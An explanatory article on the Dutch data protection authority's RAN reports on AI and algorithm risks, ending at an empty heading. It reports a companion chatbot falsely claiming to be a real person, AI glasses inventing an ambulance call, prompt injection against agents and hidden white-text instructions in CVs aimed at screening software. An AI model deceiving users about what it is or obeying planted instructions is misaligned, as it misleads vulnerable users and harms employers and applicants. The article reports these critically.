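# The Dutch data protection authority's report on AI and algorithm risks (RAN)

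## What is the RAN, who writes it and how does it reach its judgements?

The Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland (RAN) is a report on the risks that algorithms and artificial intelligence pose to people in the Netherlands. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, has published it about twice a year since July 2023. The report covers both government and business. In it, the AP identifies the risks that concern it and recommends what ministers, parliament and organisations should do about them, but it does not fine anyone on the basis of the RAN alone.

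Early in 2023 the AP, which already enforced the law on personal data, also began coordinating the supervision of algorithms and AI across all sectors. It set up a department for this, the Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA), which writes the RAN. In the first edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2023), the DCA describes its job as spotting and analysing risks across society and warning people early enough to act. Sector supervisors keep the lead in their own fields, and the DCA expected the hardest problems to arise in areas without one.

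As coordinating supervisor, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) mostly gathers signals and gets other supervisors to work together, a less powerful role than the title suggests. In a position paper for parliament, the AP likewise describes taking the lead "in close cooperation" with the other digital supervisors. *Rapportage AI en Algoritmes Nederland (RAN)*, a page for professionals by the Amsterdam technology institute Waag, credits the AP with the power to investigate and punish the users of algorithmic systems. That is true, but the first edition of the RAN traces the AP's powers of investigation to privacy law and the Dutch act on police data.

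### The scandal and the rules behind the report

The childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*) gave Dutch politicians a particular reason to care about algorithms. The tax administration wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small paperwork errors, and demanded back years of childcare allowance. Many families ended up deep in debt. A risk model helped choose which applications officials would check, and it counted not having Dutch nationality against an applicant. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

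Harsh rules and the officials who applied them caused much of that damage, while the algorithm played a secondary role. The DCA concludes from this in the first edition that simple systems, in which an algorithm has only a limited role, can also do great harm. Its risk analysis therefore covers everything from a single basic algorithm to a neural network, and does not distinguish between "algorithms" and "AI". It leaves out most algorithms that only control or secure a product or process, because the DCA expects these not to affect people's rights.

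Two European laws and one Dutch database come up throughout the series. The EU's general data protection regulation (GDPR, or AVG in Dutch) governs the use of personal data. An organisation needs a legal ground to use such data, and people may ask what it holds on them. With some exceptions, they can also insist that a computer does not make important decisions about them on its own.

The AI Act is the EU regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few uses. The heaviest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, which must meet product requirements before they go on sale. For a large group of these systems, the maker does the assessment itself, as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) pointed out in 2023. The start of these duties has also been delayed. In the sixth edition of its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*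 (2026), the AP still expected the product requirements in 2026 or 2027, depending on negotiations in Europe. Six months later, Monterie (2026) wrote in *AP waarschuwt* that certain organisations must carry out a test before they use a high-risk system from December 2027.

The algorithm register is a public database in which Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Registration is largely voluntary, so the register lists only some of these algorithms.

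### Six editions and two changes of name

The DCA presented the July 2023 edition as a first picture and partly as a trial run for its method. It promised a first full report by the end of that year. That report, the second edition, added "AI" to the title, becoming *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023). The third (2024) and fourth (2025) editions kept the new title. A trade press article, PPC Land's *Netherlands regulatory sandbox to launch by 2026 as EU clarifies AI rules*, covers the fifth. At least the first three editions also exist in English.

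| Edition | Date | Title | Special themes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2023 | *Rapportage algoritmerisico's Nederland* | Practical cases, including the police's crime prediction system and banks' monitoring of payments |
| 2 | December 2023 (winter 2023/2024) | *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* | First full edition, planned to draw on signals from other supervisors |
| 3 | Summer 2024 | *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* | AI and information in a democracy; democratic control of AI; profiling, selection and random samples |
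| 4 | February 2025 | *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* | Chatbot apps for friendship and mental health |
| 5 | Summer 2025 | RAN, fifth edition | Emotion recognition; the "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can try out AI under supervision |
| 6 | February 2026 | *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* | AI in recruitment; systemic risks |

The word "risks" was still in the title in February 2025 but was gone by February 2026. The sixth edition has a short box on what the RAN is, which gives no reason for the change but describes a somewhat different purpose. In 2023 the DCA wrote that the RAN describes risks. In 2026 it promised a picture of current "opportunities and risks", and elsewhere in that edition the AP says it will step in when worries about regulation needlessly hold back innovation.

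The new title probably reflects a modest shift of emphasis. The DCA already praised useful algorithms in health care and farming in the first edition. That edition's introduction also spells out the abbreviation as "Rapportage Algoritmes Nederland", leaving out the mention of risks that appears in the title on the cover.

Waag lists an "AI-Impactbarometer" as part of the RAN without explaining what it measures. *AI-Impactbarometer op rood* (Visser, 2026) appeared in the trade paper Computable on 5 March 2026, shortly after the RAN's sixth edition. Its headline described the barometer as red and the AP as demanding quick action from the cabinet. The barometer may well be separate from the RAN's table of ratings, which the AP calls by another name and whose colours run from green through pink to dark purple, with no red. The barometer's scale remains unclear.

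At two editions a year, a seventh would have been due in the summer of 2026. The AP also publishes findings on AI outside the series, so a news story about an AP warning may not be based on a RAN. For example, on 29 October 2026, Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026) reported on a sample of debt collection agencies, without mentioning the RAN. Some of the agencies used AI to estimate how likely they were to recover a debt, or to search registers and social media for information about debtors.

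### Where the evidence comes from

Nobody has a full list of the algorithms in use in the Netherlands. In the first edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote that without such an overview, one cannot really determine which of these algorithms give most cause for concern. It added that a coordinating supervisor finds it hard to observe how well organisations control their risks. The DCA therefore bases the RAN on its judgement of signals of very different quality, not on a measurement like an unemployment figure, and makes no forecasts.

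Much of the RAN's material comes from other sources. The first two pages of the sixth edition's opening chapter have more than thirty notes, for claims on subjects such as AI music on Spotify and a lawsuit by the parents of an American teenager. On public trust, the first edition relies on a survey by the consultancy KPMG, in which only 20 to 30% of people trusted the use of algorithms, whether by government bodies, banks or tech companies. For trends in incidents, the DCA uses a monitor that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compiles from news reports.

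The AP also does some research of its own. Before the 2025 parliamentary election, it tested the voting advice that chatbots gave. For the third edition, it studied how well municipal democracy controls algorithms and found several safeguards missing. In a later position paper, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) argued that many of those conclusions also apply to regional and national government. The RAN also draws on findings from supervision and on calls for input, in which the DCA puts questions to companies, experts and the public.

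One case illustrates how the DCA gets from a signal to a judgement. In late June 2023 the education minister halted an algorithm that the student finance agency DUO used to detect fraud, after journalists had looked into possible discrimination. The DCA concluded that awareness of such risks was high, and that government bodies' internal checks were not yet robust enough to rely on. The halt supports the first conclusion fairly well, but one agency's failure can only illustrate the second, which is a claim about government in general. The AP had other cases in mind too, including the benefits scandal, but these are only the cases that came to light, so they don't show how often internal checks work.

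Reliance on news coverage also draws attention towards whatever is new. The DCA recognised this from the start, writing in 2023 that harm from existing algorithms often stays "under the radar" while new technology gets immediate attention. It sometimes tries to correct for what it can't see. In the sixth edition, the AP reports more incidents in which chatbots affected people's mental health. It expects the true number to be higher, because some cases never become visible and because researchers have found chatbots giving harmful advice. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the number of cases.

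### The control overview and its ratings

The most compact judgement in the RAN is a table that the AP calls the *beheersingsbeeld*, or control overview. It rates how well the Netherlands manages algorithms and AI on nine points, called pillars. Each pillar gets one of four ratings: on course (green), needs attention (light pink), needs heightened attention (purple) or insufficient progress (dark purple). A sentence or two of explanation goes with each. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens printed the ratings for two successive half-years side by side in the sixth edition:

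| Pillar | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grip on fast-changing technology | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention |
| Understanding and control of new risks | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention |
| Development of a national AI ecosystem | Needs attention | On course |
| Public trust, attention and knowledge | On course | On course |
| Frameworks and powers for supervision | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
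| Harmonised, usable standards | Needs heightened attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration and transparency | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| View of incidents and learning from them | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Governance, risk control and auditing | Needs heightened attention | Needs heightened attention |

Only three pillars changed rating. Supervisory powers fell two steps. Standards, the technical documents that turn the AI Act's requirements into terms a company can work with, fell one. These drops raised the number of pillars with insufficient progress from two to four. The AI ecosystem rose one step, which raised the number of pillars on course from one to two. No pillar remained in the mild category, "needs attention".

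The AP raised its rating for the ecosystem pillar because of investment, new initiatives and the planned Dutch "AI factory". These help people who want to build AI, but they are little evidence that anyone can keep it in check. The two pillars that fell both concern the means of keeping AI in check, so the half-year was a bad one for control in the ordinary sense of the word.

The ratings in the fourth edition, from February 2025, extend the comparison to a full year. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) then rated supervisory powers as on course, so this pillar went from the best rating to the worst in three editions. An outsider can check that fall fairly easily, since it is a matter of public record whether a country has named its supervisors and given them powers. The rating for standards improved from insufficient progress in February 2025 to heightened attention by the summer, then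 dropped back. It is less clear whether work on standards really picked up for half a year or the AP just judged it more kindly.

The table offers no way to find out. The note beneath it explains the colours but gives no thresholds, such as how many registered algorithms would raise the registration pillar's rating or how late a standard must be before progress counts as insufficient. The scale's wording is also unclear, because "insufficient progress" describes speed, while "needs attention" could describe either speed or the current state. The AP also writes in the note that the spread of AI demands a higher level of control every year, so a pillar's rating can drop even if nothing about it has got worse.

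A good rating needs to be read with the same care. Public trust, attention and knowledge share one pillar, which was on course in both halves of the comparison. Yet beside the green rating in the sixth edition, the AP describes trust in algorithms and AI as fragile. The improvements it saw were in the attention people pay to algorithms and, apparently, in the control of their risks.

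## What has the RAN found about chatbots, AI incidents and risks to society as a whole?

The RAN's firmest findings are about chatbots, because the AP tested them itself. Its findings on AI incidents and on risks to society as a whole are based on news reports, other people's research and comparisons with sectors such as banking.

### Chatbots as voting aids

Many Dutch voters consult an online voting aid before an election. The two best known, Kieskompas and StemWijzer, ask users whether they agree with a series of political statements and compare the answers with the parties' positions. Before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the AP tested whether four well-known chatbots could do the same job. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) mentions three of them, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

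The AP used the statements in the two voting aids to build profiles that each matched one party's positions. It gave these profiles to the chatbots and asked for the top three parties to vote for. It could then check whether the advice included the matching party. For example, a profile built from the positions of the Christian democratic CDA should result in advice to vote for the CDA.

When the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tested the voting advice of four chatbots, the CDA, BBB, SGP and DENK hardly ever came first, even when the input matched their positions exactly, according to Security Management's *AP waarschuwt chatbots geven vertekend stemadvies*. The regulator's press release, *AP warns* (2025), reports that the far-right PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, together took first place in over 56% of cases. Dutch News puts their shares at 30% and 25%.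 With one of the chatbots, the two parties together came first in more than 80% of cases.

The chatbots sent most left-progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-conservative ones to the PVV, and almost never recommended a party in the centre. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this a vacuum cleaner effect. The chatbots seem to have recognised roughly which side a profile was on, but not to have distinguished between the parties on that side.

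The AP says nobody can find out why a chatbot gives particular advice, because the models are not transparent. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA were the two largest parties after the 2023 election, so one guess is that the models had learned from a lot of text about them. D66, which the chatbots seldom put first, won the most votes in 2025.

The design's strength is that every profile has a right answer. A complete set of positions that fits one party is also about the easiest case a voting aid can get, so the failures are more significant. Real voters agree with one party on housing and another on asylum, and may type only a sentence or two, so there is often no single right answer to compare the advice with.

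The 56% figure doesn't measure how many voters would get bad advice, because a chatbot that favours the PVV gives the right answer to someone whose views are closest to that party's. The effect on an election also depends on how many people ask chatbots for advice. In a survey reported by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, only 8.4% of people aged 35 to 54 and 5.9% of those aged 55 and over said they were likely to use AI for political advice. Younger people may be more open to it. The sixth edition cites research in which 11% of 18- to 34-year-olds used chatbots for news, compared with 5% of all Dutch people.

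The AP's advice against using chatbots to choose a party doesn't depend on these numbers, because voters, researchers and journalists can't check how a chatbot works as they can with an ordinary voting aid. The companies had said they were taking steps to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, but the AP found that these steps often failed. It repeated the warning in February 2026, ahead of the municipal elections.

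### Companions, therapists and children

A year before the voting test, the AP tested nine chatbot apps for the fourth edition. Some were companion apps, which imitate a friend, a partner or some other trusted person, and the others claim to improve the user's mental health. *In het kort* (2025), the AP's short summary of that edition, describes the test.

The AP tested whether the chatbots were open and consistent about being AI, how they responded to mental problems, and what they did in a crisis. To test the crisis response, it used an indirect remark, an indirect reference to an action and an explicit statement, and noted each time whether the chatbot referred the user to a source of help. The chatbots hardly ever did. On 21 October 2024, the AP asked a companion app playing a therapist whether it was a person. The app answered that it was a "100% real live person" and, when asked again,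 denied being a chatbot.

The AP tested nine apps, a small sample of a large market. People worldwide installed AI chatbots of all kinds about 630 million times in the first eight months of 2024. The AP concluded that the current generation of these apps is generally not transparent or reliable enough and is risky in a crisis, which is somewhat broader than its test supports. But a chatbot that poses as a therapist and claims to be human is a serious failure even if only one app does it. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned some forms of manipulative and deceptive AI, which should prevent the worst harm from such chatbots.

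By the sixth edition, OpenAI had adapted ChatGPT after criticism of its use for therapy, Anthropic had enabled Claude to end a conversation, and Meta had announced measures for conversations with children. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens doubts that this is enough. Users can often get around the safeguards easily, and companies keep adding features, such as explicit content, that bring new risks.

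The fifth edition, in July 2025, covered software that tries to recognise people's emotions. The AP called the practice dubious and risky in the headline of its announcement. In a note on recruitment in the sixth edition, the AP gives two reasons why the AI Act bans such systems in recruitment. They can discriminate, and the science behind them is weak because emotions differ so much between situations and cultures. The second problem is harder to fix, because a better camera won't help if a face doesn't reliably show what someone feels.

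The sixth edition has a section on children, in which the AP relies on research by others, much of it foreign. In a British study, 64% of children used AI chatbots, as did 71% of vulnerable children. About a quarter of the vulnerable group would rather talk to a chatbot than to a person, and 23% used one because they had nobody else to talk to. Statistics Netherlands found in 2024 that 34% of Dutch 12- to 18-year-olds used chatbots, but that figure covers any use, including homework.

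The AP argues that children are less able to judge what a chatbot tells them. In one study it cites, 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted information from an AI companion, compared with 20% of those aged 15 to 17. Some companion apps reward frequent use with phone calls or more personal conversations, which the AP thinks can be addictive for children. The serious incidents it mentions, including conversations that encouraged self-harm, happened in other countries. These incidents make the risk credible for the Netherlands too, but they don't show how often Dutch children come to harm.

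The Dutch government advises parents to keep their children off social media until they are 15, but this advice does not cover chatbots or companion apps. Schools will get new learning goals on digital skills in 2027, with a transition period until 2031, which the AP considers too slow.

Chatbots are now built into other products too. In November 2026 the AP advised consumers against buying glasses with a camera and a built-in AI assistant (Leudal.nieuws.nl, *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*, 2026). It had examined six models and tested two of them at length. During a simulated resuscitation, one pair said several times that an ambulance was on its way, although nobody had called one. One pair also gave dating advice to an adult who expressed interest in a minor. This study was not part of the RAN, but the problem is familiar from the chatbot tests, where assistants also sounded convincing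 when they were wrong.

### What the incident figures measure

Tests can show that a chatbot fails, but not how often people are harmed, so the AP uses the OECD's monitor of news reports. The monitor covers incidents, which have caused harm, and hazards, which could cause harm, and sorts them by theme.

The number of such reports is rising, but their share of all news about AI has fallen slightly. Four themes take up a growing part of the coverage: synthetic media such as deepfakes, the safety of children, cyberattacks and fraud, and disruption of the labour market. Coverage of some of these more than doubled in three years, although there are still few reports about jobs. Coverage of other themes rises and falls with events. Reports about election interference, for example, peaked around elections such as the one in Romania in 2024.

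Self-driving cars, privacy, biometric data, online platforms and health make up a shrinking share of media reports, but this doesn't mean the risks have fallen. The number of cases can rise while the share falls, because journalists write even more about something else. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens offers another explanation, that these themes have merged with broader stories about AI and become harder to pick out. It also warns that media reports do not perfectly represent what happens in practice. For instance, a family that an algorithm wrongly selects for a check may not know about the algorithm.

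There is no count of AI incidents yet comparable to the one for data breaches, many of which organisations must report under the GDPR. This is one reason the AP keeps calling for better reporting of AI incidents. The AP received 39,407 data breach reports in 2025, according to Hart van Nederland's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026). Cases in which criminals took over an account rose from 607 in 2024 to 1,742 in 2025. The AP warned in July 2026 that AI increases the risk of phishing and cyberattacks. The near tripling fits that warning, but the figures don't show in how many cases the criminals used AI.

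### How a manageable risk becomes a systemic one

The second chapter of the sixth edition covers systemic risks, which threaten society as a whole and not only individual people. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains them by describing the channels that spread or strengthen an ordinary risk.

Dependence on a single supplier is one way AI can put society as a whole at risk. If one organisation's AI system fails, its staff can perhaps do the work by hand for a day, but if most of a sector uses the same system, those organisations are all affected at once and may have no alternative to switch to. A foreign government can also use such dependence to exert pressure. The AP points to the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which it says could carry out only basic tasks after US sanctions affected its mail servers. That case is only a comparison, because it concerned ordinary IT rather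 than AI.

Systems can also depend on each other, so a fault in shared software may spread to electricity, communications and transport even if each organisation has secured its own systems. Feedback loops work more slowly. When developers train an AI system on AI output, small errors can build up and move the results further from reality.

The AP gives six examples, including discrimination in recruitment and the spread of disinformation before the Romanian election. The clearest is automated trading. On 10 October 2025, cryptocurrency prices fell after news about trade relations between the United States and China. Many trading programs reacted by selling, which pushed prices down further and led other programs to sell as well. By the AP's figures, about $7 billion disappeared in 40 minutes, including $3.2 billion in the first minute.

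The crash could have happened even if every program worked as intended. Selling when the price drops is sensible for one trader but dangerous when thousands do it at once. The AP infers from the speed of the crash that algorithms played a large role, since people cannot react that fast. This is convincing, though speed alone doesn't show how similar the programs were.

The AP compares the sell-off with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes. A large fund's algorithm was selling $4.1 billion worth of futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price fixed now. The US regulators who investigated the crash found that the algorithm based its selling on trading volume and ignored the price, whereas the AP says it sold more as the price fell. Following volume also creates a loop, because panic trading raises the volume and the algorithm then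 sells more. A pause in trading stopped the fall, and prices recovered most of their losses the same day.

Both cases demonstrate the mechanism well. They are weaker evidence of harm to society, because the AP mentions wider effects that could follow from a crash, such as damage to pensions, but does not show that they have happened.

Trading programs like these can be very simple, and the AP uses this to criticise current law. The AI Act identifies general-purpose models with systemic risk largely by the computing power used to train them. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services. A simple algorithm that a whole sector relies on can fall outside both laws. Finance has its own rules for these risks, so the gap matters most in sectors without such rules.

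To close the chapter, the AP borrows a model with three lines of defence from the Dutch central bank:

| Line of defence | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Remove threats | Analyse where dependence and concentration are growing, work out scenarios and reduce the danger | Mainly politicians, policymakers and supervisors, because single organisations can change little |
| Increase resilience | Build safety into systems at the design stage, with the help of technical standards | Mainly developers and the bodies that write standards |
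| Limit damage | Halt the process, isolate the affected systems and switch to alternatives | Organisations in each sector |

In the 2010 crash, pausing trading was an example of the third line. The first line would have been to notice beforehand that too many traders depended on similar programs.

The AP is optimistic that what worked for banks can work for AI. But bank supervisors could inspect banks' books and demand larger financial buffers, and nobody has a comparable view of AI across the Dutch economy. The second line also needs standards, and the AP itself rates progress on them as insufficient. For now the model is useful for sorting measures, but it is not yet a plan, because the chapter leaves open which ministry or supervisor should do what, and by when.

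### AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can carry out actions by itself, such as looking up information, operating a browser or making a payment. The sixth edition cites a McKinsey survey of nearly 2,000 organisations, most of which were already experimenting with agents. The AP suspects that some products sold as agents are ordinary chatbots. It also expects people to encounter agents without looking for them, because companies are building them into browsers and operating systems such as Windows 11.

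An agent needs access to be useful, such as access to your calendar to book a haircut, but that access also makes it risky. An agent that makes a mistake may delete data or send money to the wrong person, rather than just produce a wrong text as a chatbot would. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens writes that there is no robust solution for this yet, and suggests limiting agents' access to outside sources.

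Agents can also cause problems when several of them act at once. The AP gives the example of agents that manage cloud computing services and all start moving capacity around during a disruption. Each change is meant to help, but together they make the disruption worse, and services fail one after another. This resembles the trading programs, except that agents can be harder to predict. The AP calls such scenarios "not hypothetical" because the technology is developing quickly, but the cloud example is an illustration, not a recorded incident.

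The RAN advises giving an agent one specific task, restricting what it can access, requiring a person's approval for critical decisions and building in a way to stop it. Organisations that use several agents should keep an up-to-date overview of what each is allowed to do, and test for chain reactions beforehand, because agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

In early 2026 the AP also warned about the security risks of OpenClaw, an agent that was quickly gaining users. In an answer to parliamentary questions, the government also saw risks to privacy and security, above all in experimental assistants with broad access to people's apps (Tweede Kamer, 2026). It added that it may become unclear who is responsible for what an assistant does.

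## What has the RAN found about algorithms that select people?

A selection model is an algorithm that picks people or files for a check, an offer or a rejection. Insurers use such models to search claims for fraud, and employers use them to sort applicants. The AP has repeatedly complained that organisations often cannot show that their models select fairly.

The third edition, published in English as the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), has a chapter on models that look for fraud. Almost everyone comes into contact with one, but people usually don't notice unless something looks suspicious. The chapter's examples of the harm that errors can do include the childcare benefits scandal and SyRI, a system for detecting social security fraud that a court found to violate the right to privacy. The chapter also returns to the student finance agency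 DUO. An investigation concluded that DUO's fraud checks had discriminated, and the government apologised.

### Why the errors stay hidden

The chapter uses an imaginary travel insurer to explain the problem. When a customer files a claim, the insurer adds what it already knows about the customer, and a model estimates the chance of fraud. An inspector then investigates the claims with a high estimated chance of fraud.

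Bias can enter this process in several ways. If the insurer's database garbles claims in a foreign language, the model will make more mistakes about the people who file them. If inspectors used to suspect one group too readily, the model will reproduce that bias. Even with perfect data, a model can disadvantage people because of their origin without having any data on it. For example, it might use their holiday destination, which may depend partly on their migration background.

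A model's selections can also produce data that seems to confirm the model. Suppose an insurer's old data links a certain country to fraud. Claims from that country get higher scores, so inspectors investigate more of them and, partly for that reason, find more fraud. When the insurer retrains the model on the new cases, the country counts even more heavily.

This is because an organisation only finds out the truth about the people it checks. In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency receives 10,000 applications, and its model picks 500 for a check. Inspectors find serious errors in 100 of them, so the agency knows that the model was right about 100 people and wrong about 400. It doesn't know how many of the other 9,500 applications contain serious errors. The agency would have the same records if 50 did, which would mean the model caught two thirds of all applications with serious errors,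 or if 900 did, which would mean it caught one in ten.

### What a random sample adds

The AP proposes checking some people at random as well. In the invented example, the agency checks a random 500 of the 9,500 remaining applications and finds serious errors in 10 of them, or 2%. If the rest are similar, there are about 190 errors among the 9,500, and the model caught 100 of roughly 290 errors, about a third. The model is still of some use, since errors are ten times as common among the people it picked.

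In the AP's example, an insurer sends a random 10% of claims straight to an inspector before the model makes its estimate. The insurer can then use this sample to compare groups. Suppose people of one nationality filed 95% of the claims the model selects, but only 15% of the fraudulent claims in the random sample. The model then seems to select claims from that nationality far more often than the fraud justifies.

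A random sample can also counter automation bias, people's tendency to assume that the computer is right. If inspectors don't know whether a file came from the model or the sample, they have to judge it on its contents. And because the sample doesn't depend on old patterns, it can turn up new kinds of fraud.

The random sample doubles the number of checks the agency in the example has to do, and 490 of the 500 extra checks concern people who made no serious error. That may be acceptable if a check means that an official rereads a form. It is harder to justify if a check means a home visit, and the AP warns that a random draw does not by itself justify searching someone's house. Some models block things, such as suspicious online orders. To get a sample there, the shop instead has to let some suspicious orders through and find out whether they were really fraudulent.

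The random sample can also be too small. If 500 files contain ten errors, the true number of errors among the 9,500 could easily be 90 or 350. Comparing groups is even harder, because only the files with errors count, and 15% of ten files is one or two people. An agency that looks for a rare kind of fraud may need thousands of random checks before it can say much about discrimination. The AP acknowledges that the sample must be large enough and that the right percentage differs from model to model.

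The results also depend on the inspectors. If they judge one group more harshly, they will find more "fraud" in that group in the random sample as well. The AP calls the method "worth considering" in many cases. That seems about right, since the chapter's example is a hypothetical insurer and not an agency that has tried the method.

### More than a hundred models at the tax authority

In 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) asked the Dutch tax authority how it selects people and businesses for checks. The inquiry was part of the AP's regular supervision, not the RAN, but it shows the problem in a real organisation. The AP set out its concerns in a letter to the responsible state secretary, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025).

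The tax authority used more than 100 selection models. For over half of them, it based the selection criteria on general experience or had not recorded its reasons. It did not seem to check regularly for discrimination. In some cases no person was involved before a decision, or the tax authority did not know whether one was. According to the letter, the law doesn't always require human involvement, for example when a decision has no significant effect on anyone.

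An official who has seen thousands of tax returns may well know where the mistakes are. But much of that experience comes from returns that somebody had already chosen to check, so the official, like a model, can miss mistakes in kinds of returns that are rarely checked. The AP relied on the tax authority's written answers and did not test the models for the letter. Its findings therefore show that the tax authority could not prove its selection was fair, but not how often it discriminated.

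The AP had already explained in October 2024 when automated risk selection is allowed without a special law. An organisation must investigate and address the risk of discrimination beforehand and keep checking for it afterwards. A person must also meaningfully review a case before selection can have significant consequences for someone. In the letter of August 2025, the AP urgently asked the tax authority for a plan by 1 December to test all the models against these conditions and fix them where necessary. It also wanted the authority to consider whether it needed a special law after all, and to test every new model before using it.

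As the third edition pointed out, testing whether a model picks people of a certain origin too often requires knowing their origin, but the GDPR prohibits most uses of data on things like ethnicity, religion and health. The AP offered a partial solution in September 2026, according to *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole* (Monterie, 2026). The tax authority may test its models with sensitive data that it already holds lawfully, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias.

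Under the AP's conditions, the arrangement is temporary, and the tax authority must meanwhile look for a lasting solution, possibly through an experimental law. It also may not correct a biased model simply by adding the sensitive characteristic as another factor. The AP warns that correcting bias can make a model less accurate, and says the correction must not make selection arbitrary. The difficulty remains for characteristics on which the tax authority holds no data.

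On 11 November 2026 the AP published a broader assessment, in which the tax authority failed on ten of twelve data protection points. According to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026), the tax authority still could not show that people were meaningfully involved in decisions, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in automated selection. The AP found the improvements slow. The tax authority replied that it would need several more years to fix data protection everywhere. The assessment covers 2024 to mid-2026, according to the state secretary's letter in 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026), so it predates the AP's approval of the tests with sensitive data.

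Other public bodies have similar gaps. For *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2025), Drouen, Ridderbos-Hovingh and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 86 public service organisations and held group interviews with eleven. The eleven had generally not explicitly considered the risk of discrimination when they developed and managed their models. All of them reviewed their models afterwards, but some reviews only covered whether the technology worked. Drouen and colleagues call their findings indicative because only 36 organisations completed the questionnaire.

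The AP's warning about automation bias suggests that selection affects how an official then treats a file, though many of the interviewed organisations believed it does not. The study did not examine the models in use, so it can't show whether this happens, but an organisation could test it by mixing in random files and comparing the outcomes.

The AP's later survey of debt collection agencies similarly led it to demand that a staff member who can answer for the outcome take part in important decisions, Nieuws.nl reports.

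### Recruitment, from vacancy to interview

Employers select people too, and the sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), follows an applicant through the whole process. AI can now play a part at every step:

| Step | What AI does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the vacancy | A language model drafts the text | The wording puts off suitable people |
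| Spreading it | A platform chooses who sees which job | Some people never see a job that would suit them |
| Sorting CVs | Software scores applications and may reject them | The score depends on keywords or even the file format |
| Games and tests | Software scores skills and behaviour | Candidates can hardly dispute the result |
| First interview | A virtual recruiter analyses the answers | Certain accents lower the score |

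The evidence is weaker for the first step, writing vacancies, than for spreading them. The AP mentions an Amazon tool that learned from ten years of mostly male CVs to prefer men, but this is only indirect evidence because the tool rated candidates rather than writing vacancies. On spreading vacancies, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta discriminated, because Facebook showed vacancies for stereotypically male jobs disproportionately to men and those for stereotypically female jobs disproportionately to women.

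By one estimate, more than half of applicants also use AI to tailor their CVs and letters. Employers therefore receive more applications and use software to sort them. Some applicants hide instructions in white text for the software to rank them first, and those who tried this said they got far more invitations. If this works, an applicant's ranking depends partly on whether they know the trick.

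Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply to recruitment software, a provider must show that its system helps pick the most suitable candidate, and how it does so. The provider must also show that the system does not discriminate, and be able to explain to a candidate how the system reached its score, advice or choice. The AP adds that the whole procedure has to be accurate and fair, not just each system.

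Accuracy may be the hardest of these to prove, for the same reason as in fraud detection. An employer sees how well the people it hired do their jobs, but not how the people it rejected would have done. To find out, it could invite some low-scoring applicants at random, as the AP proposed for fraud models that block people.

### Spotting fish to become a bus driver

Game-based assessments illustrate all of these requirements. The candidate performs a timed task, and software uses their choices and behaviour to score their skills and potential. Employers often use these games as a first filter, especially for jobs that require little or mid-level vocational training. Applicants for one bus driver job had to spot fish and birds in a game before the employer would consider their application.

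Providers present the games as a more inclusive way to recruit, but the AP notes that scientists disagree about this. The games can disadvantage people with a disability, few digital skills or a poor internet connection, and are difficult to challenge. One municipality sorted candidates into high, medium and low fit and continued with the first two groups, although it said it looked at low-fit candidates before rejecting them. The provider claimed that the traits it measured were innate and changed only slowly, so playing again would hardly change the score. The AP thinks candidates should be able to refuse a game without dropping out of the procedure.

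The AP also tried out an assessment tool, using an invented vacancy for a sales manager and three fictional candidates. The tool tested verbal, numerical and logical reasoning and work-related behaviour. A candidate received a five-page report that described general strengths and weaknesses but did not mention the job. The employer received 26 pages about the same person, with a score for each competence and a verdict on whether the candidate could reach the required level. One candidate read that they were lively, talkative and sociable, while the employer read that "showing understanding" was a pitfall for them.

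The employer also got a ranking of the candidates by overall score, without a margin of error. Neither the employer nor the candidates could work out how the tool had calculated that score. The AP points out that one candidate scored above average on cognitive skills but received an overall score of only 53%. The overall score also includes behaviour, which could explain the low score, but the candidate had no way to know that. With one tool and three candidates, the test is weak evidence about the market, and it did not measure accuracy or discrimination. It does show how a candidate can lack the information needed to object to a rejection.

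### How small biases add up

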